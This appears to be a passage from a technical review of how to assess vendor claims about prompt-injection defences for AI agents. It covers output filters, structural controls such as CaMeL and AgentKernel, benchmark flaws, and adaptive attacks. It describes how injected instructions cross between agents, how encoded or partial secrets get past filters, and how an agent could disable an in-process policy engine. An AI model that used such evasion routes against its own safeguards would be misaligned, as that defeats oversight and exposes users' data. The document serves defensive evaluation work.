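Only the two configurations with the output filter had no leaks. Deep and colleagues ran each three times for 500 rounds and again recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. With every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but the worst score was 0.10. A single exposed secret would have scored 0.30, so these leaks revealed only the chatbot's name or pieces of its instructions.

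The output filter is ordinary code that blocks a response if it contains text copied from the system prompt, including the secrets. The scoring program searched responses for the exact secrets, ignoring capitalization, and for the chatbot's name and any seven or more consecutive words from the prompt. The filter therefore blocked much the same text that the scoring program counted as a leak.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss paraphrases, indirect disclosures and secrets that the model encodes or spells out one character at a time. A response containing such a leak could have passed the filter and still scored zero. The attacking system also used the scores to decide which attacks to develop, so a leak that scored zero would not have led it to develop that attack further. Deep and colleagues tested only single-message attacks, not longer conversations.

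The zero result is good evidence that the filter blocks copied text, which a conformance test could also have shown, but it does not show that the chatbot leaked no secrets. Deep and several colleagues work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

They also advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts and let a separate service use those secrets when needed. This recommendation has a stronger structural basis, because a model that never receives a password cannot reveal it in any form. The developer would still have to check that the model cannot get the password from the service, and that an attacker cannot misuse the service without knowing the password.

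### Whether every path passes through the rule

A safeguard can guarantee protection only if it covers every path that leads to the harm. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries. If the agent's code opens a network connection directly, FORGE does not check it, so the guarantee does not apply. Developers can extend FORGE to other paths once they have identified them.

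Coverage can also change when someone adapts a defence to a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) tests a "CaMeL-style" defence for agents that run commands on a computer. This adaptation kept the idea of a policy based only on the user's request but, unlike CaMeL, did not replace the agent's main loop. Across five models, with 200 pairings of an attack and a task for each, the researchers found no distinguishable reduction in successful attacks compared with the undefended baseline. They apply this result only to their own adaptation. A vendor with a "CaMeL-style" product would need to show that its version has the features CaMeL's guarantee depends on.

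### Whether the agent can alter the rule

A policy engine can be correct and still fail if the agent can change it or switch it off. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the same process as the agent. Code inside a process, which is a running program with its own memory, can generally read and change that memory, so a compromised agent could alter the policy, skip the check or call a tool directly. Microsoft itself describes the toolkit as governing agents at the application level, without operating-system isolation.

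The risk that an agent will disable its own policy engine depends on what the agent can do. A model that can only write tool calls cannot edit the program's memory, even if an attacker has fooled it completely. But if one of its tools runs code in the same process as the engine, that code might change the engine's rules. Two agents could therefore have the same policy engine and pass the same tests, even though only one of the agents might be able to disable the engine.

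With AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues propose putting the controls in a separate "kernel" that handles all of an agent's access to models, tools and storage. Their guarantee depends on the agent having no other route to these resources, such as a stored password or direct access to files, and they leave ensuring this to whoever deploys the system. They have not yet thoroughly tested its security under attack or formally proved its guarantees. Their objection to shared processes is sound, but it is not evidence that AgentKernel works.

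### Whether the labels are right

A rule against sending secrets to strangers works only if the system has correct information about which data are secret and which people are strangers. CaMeL and FORGE both track this information automatically as the agent works. If the tracking is wrong, the system can enforce the rule perfectly and still send a secret to a stranger.

Garby and colleagues describe such an error in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a public variable, "rich", to true, then changes it to false if a customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. But its value reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send an email that depends on that value. Untrusted data cannot add these steps to a CaMeL plan, so an outside attacker would need a plan that already contained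 them.

Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the software around CaMeL's interpreter. This software retries a program after a failure, and each attempt can reveal one bit of information about a secret, such as whether a number is above 500, depending on whether a policy blocks it. Repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret because CaMeL does not track information that passes through the retry loop. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and that its developers call work on such a proof a "crucial direction" for the future.

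Labels can also be wrong because an attacker controls the data behind them. A user might ask an agent to delete the largest file in a folder without naming it. FORGE's policy finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent is deleting that one. But if a search returns only one file, that file counts as the largest, even if it is the one the attacker wants deleted. Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that refuses the deletion if any other listing shows a different file as the largest.

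Some labels also require human judgement. To test CaMeL on their refund cases and similar tasks, Zhang and colleagues had to decide which fields in each tool's results to trust. An order record and a buyer's complaint may reach the agent through the same tool, but only the order record should determine the refund. If a developer marked the whole result as trusted, CaMeL could enforce its policy correctly and still let the buyer set the refund amount.

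### Sound controls that fail together

Two controls that each work as designed can still allow an attack when connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the information to an outside address.

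The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data, and it did not change their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. CaMeL trusts requests from an agent's user, and the notification agent's user was the coordinating agent. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

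Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read. They tested both arrangements on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. Every attack that succeeded against the individual CaMeL agents had crossed between agents in this way. No attacks succeeded against one model, GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so its results can't be used to measure how much either defence helped.

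Singh and Srinivasa found a similar problem with a coding agent that had to upload status reports. A guard checked the destination of each request, and a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) blocked all network access. Since the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads, a separate program called the mediator sent requests from outside the sandbox after the guard approved them.

Their larger experiment used 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary tasks, with two runs of each.

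| Controls | Harmful outcomes in 36 attack runs | Successes in 24 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check for copied secrets | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. The mediator made those tasks possible again, but it also delivered secrets to the approved address because it checked each request's destination and not its contents.

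Singh and Srinivasa then had the mediator block any request that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. In two runs of the same task, the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line, and the check missed it. In a separate experiment, encoded secrets got past the same check. The researchers' leak detector also missed three encoded secrets, which they found only by decoding the messages afterwards. The output filter test by Deep and colleagues could not detect these kinds of leak.

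A much narrower rule worked better. The mediator accepted only a fixed public message, with or without an encoded copy of a public file. At first this stopped both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had formatted a line break differently. After Singh and Srinivasa allowed for such differences, both legitimate uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed. The rule could exclude the secret in any form, without having to recognise it, because it listed what the agent was allowed to send. It would be of little use for an agent that had to write its own reports.

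Each of these experiments used one model and a small set of handwritten attacks that did not adapt to the controls, so they cannot show how often such failures happen in practice. Still, the failures show that a buyer cannot infer the safety of a combination from separate tests of its parts.

### How to judge a structural claim

Correct installation is evidence of protection against a specific harm to the extent that each of the four premises has its own support. A vendor should therefore state the specific protection it claims, such as "no incoming email can make the assistant send mail", before offering tests as evidence. The claim "protected against prompt injection" is too broad because it also covers false summaries, misleading recommendations and misuse of permitted tools.

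Installation tests can provide much of the evidence that actions pass through the rule and that the agent cannot change it. They need to cover the whole deployed system, including connections between controls. To check whether the rule excludes the harm, a reviewer can assume that the attacker already controls the model and look for a harmful sequence of actions that the rule still allows. The reviewer should also ask who assigns the labels and whether an attacker could influence them.

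If this review finds no way to cause the named harm, the vendor does not also need to show that the model resists persuasion. If the rule depends on recognising harmful content, or if some paths remain unchecked, the vendor still needs efficacy evidence for those parts. The company that removed its assistant's sending tool could reasonably claim that incoming email cannot make the assistant send mail, once it had ruled out other ways for the assistant to do so. It would need different evidence to claim that employees can trust the assistant's summaries.

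## What does a score on a fixed set of attacks show?

Vendors usually support their claims about a filter with its score on a static benchmark, which contains a fixed set of attacks and harmless inputs. The score is evidence of how well the filter handles those attacks. How much it shows about other attacks depends on how the testers chose the items and what they counted.

### How testers make and score a benchmark

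Testers collect attacks and harmless inputs, and label each with the verdict the filter should give. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, the manual for a program that tests the company's Guardrails filters, specifies a file in which each line holds a text and a true-or-false label for each filter. The program runs the filters on every text and compares their verdicts with the labels.

Most filters produce a score, such as a confidence between 0 and 1, and flag anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Testers therefore have to set the threshold before they can count errors, and they summarise the counts in several ways.

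| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | Share of attacks that the filter flags |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless inputs that the filter flags |
| Precision | Share of flagged inputs that are attacks |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |
| AUC | Chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input |

Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of attacks in the test as well as on the filter. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, reports two tests of a detector made by Deepset. In both, the detector caught nearly every attack and, judging by its precision, flagged about 56% of the harmless prompts. Its F1 was 0.78 in the first test and 0.87 in the second, which used the same harmless prompts but twice as many attacks.

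### Two benchmarks from product makers

Lakera, which sells a filter called Lakera Guard, runs the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), a set of 3,007 English inputs. The attacks come from public datasets and from Lakera's own database, which includes attempts by players of its prompt-injection game, Gandalf. The harmless inputs include real chat messages, public documents and "hard negatives", which contain words or patterns common in attacks.

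Lakera Guard ranks first in a score table from Lakera (2024), at 98.1%. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 92.8% and Meta's Prompt Guard 90.4%. Lakera tested the products at different times, its own in June 2024 and Amazon's in February 2025. The table gives only one figure for each product, so readers cannot tell whether a product lost points by missing attacks or by flagging harmless text.

Lakera keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, though researchers can request access. It says it has never directly trained Lakera Guard on them.

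OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a filter that uses a language model to check whether an agent's tool calls, and the data they return, fit the user's request. OpenAI tested it on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained something out of place. In one, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. The dataset is internal, but OpenAI discloses its size and mix, an example, and results for six models at several thresholds. With the default model, the filter caught 98.6% of the bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

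The examples in the documentation are easy to spot because the agent does something unrelated to the request. In the refund attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent called the right tool with the wrong amount. A high score on OpenAI's conversations is little evidence about such attacks, because OpenAI designed the filter not to flag related actions that help with the user's goal.

OpenAI's table also shows why a single summary number can mislead. The smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano, had a fairly high AUC of 0.943 but caught none of the bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. AUC covers every threshold, including many that no company would use. If a model gives its highest confidence score to more than 1% of harmless conversations, no threshold can keep false alarms to 1% and still catch anything.

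### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of OpenAI's test conversations are bad, but most companies receive far more harmless documents than attacks. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a filter detects 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million documents, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless documents | 9,999 | 989,901 |

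The share of alarms that are real attacks is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless documents, the same filter would have a precision of 99%.

Catching all 100 attacks would hardly help, because 99% of the filter's alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. OpenAI's dataset is too small to measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm among 500 harmless conversations is already 0.2%.

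The company also has to decide what to do with flagged documents. If the filter blocks them, the company loses about 100 harmless documents for every attack it stops. If employees review them, they will see so few real attacks that they may start approving everything.

False-alarm rates also vary with the harmless inputs that testers choose. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on harmless prompts from public collections, covering security and similar topics. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on test data similar to its training data, but flagged about a third of these prompts. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim had trained themselves could, at any threshold, keep its F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the prompts.

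Extra training on harmless prompts that resembled attacks removed nearly all false alarms on other prompts written in the same way, but left most of those on prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose their harmless prompts to provoke errors, so the false alarm rate of a third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. It is more relevant to a company whose staff write about security every day.

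### Test items that resemble the training data

A filter can also score well because its developers trained it on the test items, a problem researchers call contamination. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, several public prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any detector built on a modern language model. In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera says it created PINT because developers had fitted their products to every public benchmark until the scores became uninformative.

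Some public datasets are also too easy. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises popular collections for reusing a small number of outdated attack templates and pairing them with short greetings or factual questions. A filter that looks for a few suspicious words can do well on such a set.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of contamination in ten guardrail models, which are language models trained to work as filters. The test had 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Young reports separate results for nine of the models, including these five:

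| Guardrail model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

All nine models did worse on the new prompts, and the model with the best public score had the largest drop. With only 145 new prompts, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the order of the models there is uncertain.

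Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of more than 30 points unrelated to training data. The mix could therefore explain much of the drop for permissive models, but it cannot explain the result for Qwen3Guard, because Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

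The new prompts also differed in style. Young disguised most of the harmful ones as ordinary professional requests, such as research or corporate security work. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question that an honest employee might also ask. Qwen3Guard may have memorised public prompts, or it may be poor at recognising disguised requests. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove such contamination. Either way, the 91.0% was a poor guide for buyers to performance on attacks of a different style.

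A filter can score higher on a test that resembles its training data, even if it has never seen the exact test items. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on 18 public datasets to detect attacks from a language model's internal activity. When the test items were new but came from the same datasets as the training items, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left the whole test dataset out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

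Several of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier could therefore do well by learning that anything formatted like a certain company's emails is harmless. Fomin, who works for the agent-security company Zenity, showed that a classifier could identify an item's source dataset 96.6% of the time. But disabling the dataset-specific features Fomin had identified barely changed the results, so Fomin does not claim those features cause the gap.

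These results are relevant to Lakera's assurance that it does not train its filter on PINT's test items. This prevents memorisation, but some of the items come from Lakera's own database. If Lakera trains the filter on other attacks from that database, the filter's score could still benefit from their similarity to the test items.

### Different results on another benchmark

An open detector from the company ProtectAI scored 91.6% on PINT but caught only 8% of indirect prompt injections in Fomin's tests. Mozilla.ai's post reports that it caught 58% of the attacks hidden in emails and 4% of those hidden in tables, although both sets came from the same benchmark. These figures are not directly comparable with the PINT score, which also gives credit for correctly classifying harmless inputs, but a buyer who saw only the PINT score would have a very different impression of the product.

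*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. It is a platform for running many defences on many benchmarks, and its own test set covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attacks are tailored to each document and are meant to make the model add a phishing link, promote a product, or falsely report that a service is unavailable.

The next table compares these tests with two older benchmarks, Open-Prompt-Injection (OPI) and SEP. All results use the same underlying model. The PIArena attacks shown here are plain instructions, with no wording added to disguise or strengthen them.

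| Defence | Attack success, OPI | Attack success, SEP | Attack success, PIArena | Ordinary task score, PIArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 56% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 30% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 27% | 72% |
| DataFilter | 7% | 1% | 37% | 63% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 11% | 74% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard look perfect on the older benchmarks, but on PIArena each stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attention Tracker stopped them all and would have ranked first in a table showing only attack success rates, but it blocked so much text that the model could do little useful work.

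PISanitizer did comparatively well on PIArena, and it reduced attack success on *AgentDojo* from 42% to 7%. It had no effect on an adapted version of WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, where attacks succeeded 38% of the time with it and 37% without it.

Geng and colleagues also tested attacks that contain no instruction. The attacker plants a false answer in a document, and the model repeats it to a user who asks the relevant question. This worked 81% of the time both without a defence and with PIGuard, which looks for injected instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives a general reason for such differences. Benchmarks vary in how they construct attacks and which system behaviours they test, so a result on one does not show how a defence would perform on the others.

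A benchmark can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes good defences from mediocre ones. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent read them. On *AgentDojo*, this simple filter reduced attack success from 57.7% to zero, which the researchers took partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were weak. They also found software bugs and flawed success measures in public benchmarks. Agent Security Bench, for example, counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless. The filter's failure rate on that benchmark was 16.3%, which the researchers attribute to this rule.

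### Attacks that fail without any defence

If the attacks already fail against the unprotected system, even a disconnected filter will appear to stop them. This is a floor effect, in which the attack success rate starts so close to zero that it can barely fall.

A model can resist attacks because its developers trained it well. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. At that rate, about three in 1,000 attacks would succeed, and a perfect filter could prevent only those.

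A model can also be too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. In the original *AgentDojo* tests, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 0.95% against Command-R+. But Command-R+ completed only 25% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A vendor that demonstrated a filter on Command-R+ could report a very low attack success rate even if the filter did nothing. A customer who later switched to a more capable model might then find that attacks succeed.

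Testers can reveal both problems by also reporting the attack success rate without the safeguard. A fall from 40% to 2% is evidence that the safeguard prevented attacks, but a fall from 2% to 1% could easily be chance unless the test was large.

PINT and OpenAI's conversations have no such baseline because they test a detector by itself. A detector could flag 99% of the attack texts and still add little protection, because many of those texts might never have fooled the model behind it, and the detector could miss the few that would. To find out how much protection it adds, testers have to connect it to a working system and count the attacks that succeed.

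### Systems that look secure because they drop text

An attack can fail because the model handled the attacker's text correctly or because it left that text out. The difference matters for tasks that need the whole text. For example, a translator should translate a sentence that contains a command, like any other sentence. If the model omits that sentence, most benchmarks still record a success for the defence.

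*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that distinguishes these outcomes. In one test, the model must list the universities named in a document, and the researchers insert a question about the location of another university. A model that answers the question has followed the inserted text. A model that adds the university to its list has treated the text as data, and one that lists only the original universities has ignored the inserted text.

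The experiment ran 1,168 such examples on 48 combinations of models, settings and defences. "Security" is the share of cases in which the model did not follow the inserted text, and "fidelity" is the share in which the model did not drop that text.

| System | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 50.9% | 92.3% |
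| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

No combination scored highly on both measures. SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, and DefensiveTokens, which adds special tokens to the prompt, had nearly the same security on the smaller Llama model, but they changed its behavior in different ways. In cases where the undefended model had followed the inserted text, the model with SecAlign processed the text correctly 54.0% of the time and dropped it 36.6% of the time. With DefensiveTokens, it processed the text correctly 26.8% of the time and dropped it 60.3% of the time.

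The fidelity score is generous, because a refusal or a garbled answer does not lower it. But the researchers inserted all the text in question themselves, so the figures do not measure how often a defence would drop a genuine sentence from an ordinary document. Further training can also change the trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model further, rewarding it for processing the text over ignoring it. On an editing task not included in this training, the model dropped the text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and followed it in less than 1%.

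How much dropped text is acceptable depends on the job. Let *c* be the cost of losing a harmless passage and *h* the cost of a successful attack. If the system can only keep or drop a suspicious passage, it should drop the passage when the probability of an attack is above

*c* / (*c* + *h*)

For a payments agent, letting an attack through might do 99 times as much harm as dropping a legitimate passage, so the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service, dropping a legitimate passage might do four times as much harm as letting an attack through, which raises the threshold to 80%. A vendor cannot choose one setting that suits both customers, and a benchmark that doesn't count dropped legitimate text favours the payments agent's setting.

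### What fixed benchmarks are good for

Developers can use a static benchmark for regression testing, rerunning it after each change as they would an integration suite. Because the items stay the same, a clear fall in the score is probably due to the change. Developers who keep adjusting a filter to improve its score will gradually fit it to those items, so they also need a separate set of attacks that they rarely use.

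A fixed set also allows fair comparisons if testers use the same harmless inputs and set each product's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. Fomin asked a language model to judge whether texts contained attacks. Changing only the judge's instructions raised its detection rate for indirect injections from 11% to 93%, but its false-alarm rate also rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. When both systems had a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the judge detected 46.0% of indirect injections and Fomin's classifier detected 68.2%. According to *Gate AI*, the false-alarm rate is the figure that vendors' competitors report least often, so buyers often cannot make this comparison from published results.

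Fixed benchmarks are also useful for screening out weak products. If a filter misses old, public attacks, an attacker can get past it without adapting them. Few companies could use the Deepset detector, which flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts in Fomin's tests. A bad result on a relevant benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against a product than a good result is in its favour.

Buyers also have reason to consider who benefits from a result. Companies that sell defences benefit from low attack success rates (ASR), while companies that sell attack testing benefit from high ones. PromptArmor, a security company, advertises the "leading ASR on frontier models" for its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, with reported rates from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor argues that older benchmarks rely on attacks that no longer work on the best models, which fits the floor effect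 that Ma and colleagues found. Academic researchers also benefit from high rates, because a new benchmark attracts more attention if existing defences fail it. Each group chooses the attacks, the harmless inputs and the threshold that produce its headline figure, though its interest in the result doesn't make the measurements wrong.

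## What happens to reported results when attackers adapt to the defence?

A fixed set of attacks can't show what happens when an attack fails and the attacker changes it. Researchers learned how much this matters in the 2010s while trying to protect image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it, often too slightly for a person to notice. Many designers reported that their defences resisted such attacks, but Ma and colleagues recount that many of those defences failed when Anish Athalye and colleagues adapted attacks to them in 2018.

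Some designers began running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already been tested this way. An adaptive attack's reported success rate can be low because the defence is strong or because the person who designed the attack overlooked a weakness.

The principle behind this work dates back to at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers still assume that attackers know the design, because they may read it in a publication, buy the product or talk to a former employee. A defence can rely on a secret that its owner can change after a leak, such as a password, but it should not rely on the design staying secret.

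Nasr and colleagues consider it important that automated attacks work less well on language models than on image classifiers. Simple algorithms that needed little compute broke the image defences better than any person could. Similar algorithms are slow and unreliable against language models, and a well-known one makes about 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people regularly do better by trial and error. Most designers of defences therefore test with old attacks from public collections, or run a generic algorithm with little compute and without adjusting it to the defence.

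### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Tramèr is one of its authors. The study covers 12 defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has tuned against known jailbreaks.
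- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** ProtectAI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor look for attacks in text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON concludes that the calls came from injected text.

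Nasr and colleagues ran four kinds of attack, all of which follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them, scores the results, selects the most promising, and uses what it has learned to write the next ones. The first kind used the target model's internal workings to choose better words. The second used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an attacking model so that it produces more of what scored well. In the third, the search attack, a language model tried to improve on earlier attempts while a second model rated each result from 1 to 10, and in the fourth, people carried out the attack.

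These methods need different levels of access. The first requires a copy of the model. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly relied on the probabilities the target assigned to particular words, which many commercial services do not reveal. The search attack needed only the system's visible behaviour, but against filters it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 cases from *AgentDojo*. In the table below, the figure before each arrow is the success rate of one fixed attack from the benchmark. The figure after it is the share of cases in which the search found a working attack within 800 queries.

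| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| ProtectAI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
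| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The training reduces the success of the fixed attack, which worked against the original Llama model 35% of the time. However, the search attack succeeded against the original model in every case and against MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases.

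The floor effect is most extreme in the GPT-5 Mini column. The fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without an added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases when no defence was added.

On Gemini, the attacker succeeded at least 90% of the time against five of the seven defences, compared with 100% with no defence. PIGuard did best, lowering the attacker's success rate to 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This drop fits poorly with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They warn that results vary a good deal between runs of the search, and some of the drop may be due to chance. Chance may also help explain why the search did slightly better with ProtectAI's detector than without it.

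The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on other benchmarks did no better. Attacks succeeded against RPO 96% to 98% of the time, and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case. Against Data Sentinel, attacks made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring instead of the defence. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the same string many times.

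Two of the experiments show how much a result depends on what the attacker knows and how long the attacker persists. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how the defence worked and in 95% with a full description, so keeping the design secret offered only a little protection. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model made almost no progress at first, then found a few partial successes and improved rapidly, so a tester who stopped early would have recorded the defence as strong.

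#### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges, each pairing one of *AgentDojo*'s user tasks with an attacker's goal. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. In every challenge, at least one participant succeeded.

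Nasr and colleagues could compare the participants with the search on 29 scenarios. The search found a working attack in 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded in all 29. But hundreds of people may have attempted a scenario that the search attempted only once. Only three participants tried all 29, and one of them beat the search, with a success rate of 75%. The comparison is good evidence that one automated search misses some attacks, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person outperforms it.

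The success rates for individual attempts are less one-sided. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of attempts (about one in nine) succeeded without a defence and 0.4% (about one in 250) with MELON. But in a challenge with PromptGuard and a smaller Gemini model, attempts succeeded more often with the filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because the same people had improved by the time they reached the second, rather than because the filter helped attackers.

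A larger contest produced similar success rates for newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) covers 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 leading models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

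### How many attempts a real attacker can make

Critics of such tests can object that few real attackers have the time, money or skill of a research team. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) argued that researchers should limit the attacker's computing budget, and that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computing an attack needs. It also argued that robustness against an attacker who knows every part of the system is too strict a requirement in many situations. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that attackers pay for each query and risk detection if they send many suspicious ones, so it compares attacks of the same type at the same number of queries.

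Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They think a defence someone can beat with a day's use of ordinary hardware does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. This is a fair answer to a vendor who says that a product prevents prompt injection, but not to one who says only that it makes attacks harder, which might be all a customer needs.

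Their own data are more useful against that narrower claim. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working attack with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 30 with ProtectAI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the median rose from 58 with no defence to 110 with MELON. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the average number of queries needed. Even so, when the search succeeded, the defences had usually added a few dozen queries at most. Deep and colleagues needed no more than ten rounds of ten messages to extract all the secrets from chatbots using Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 with their default safety settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked every secret.

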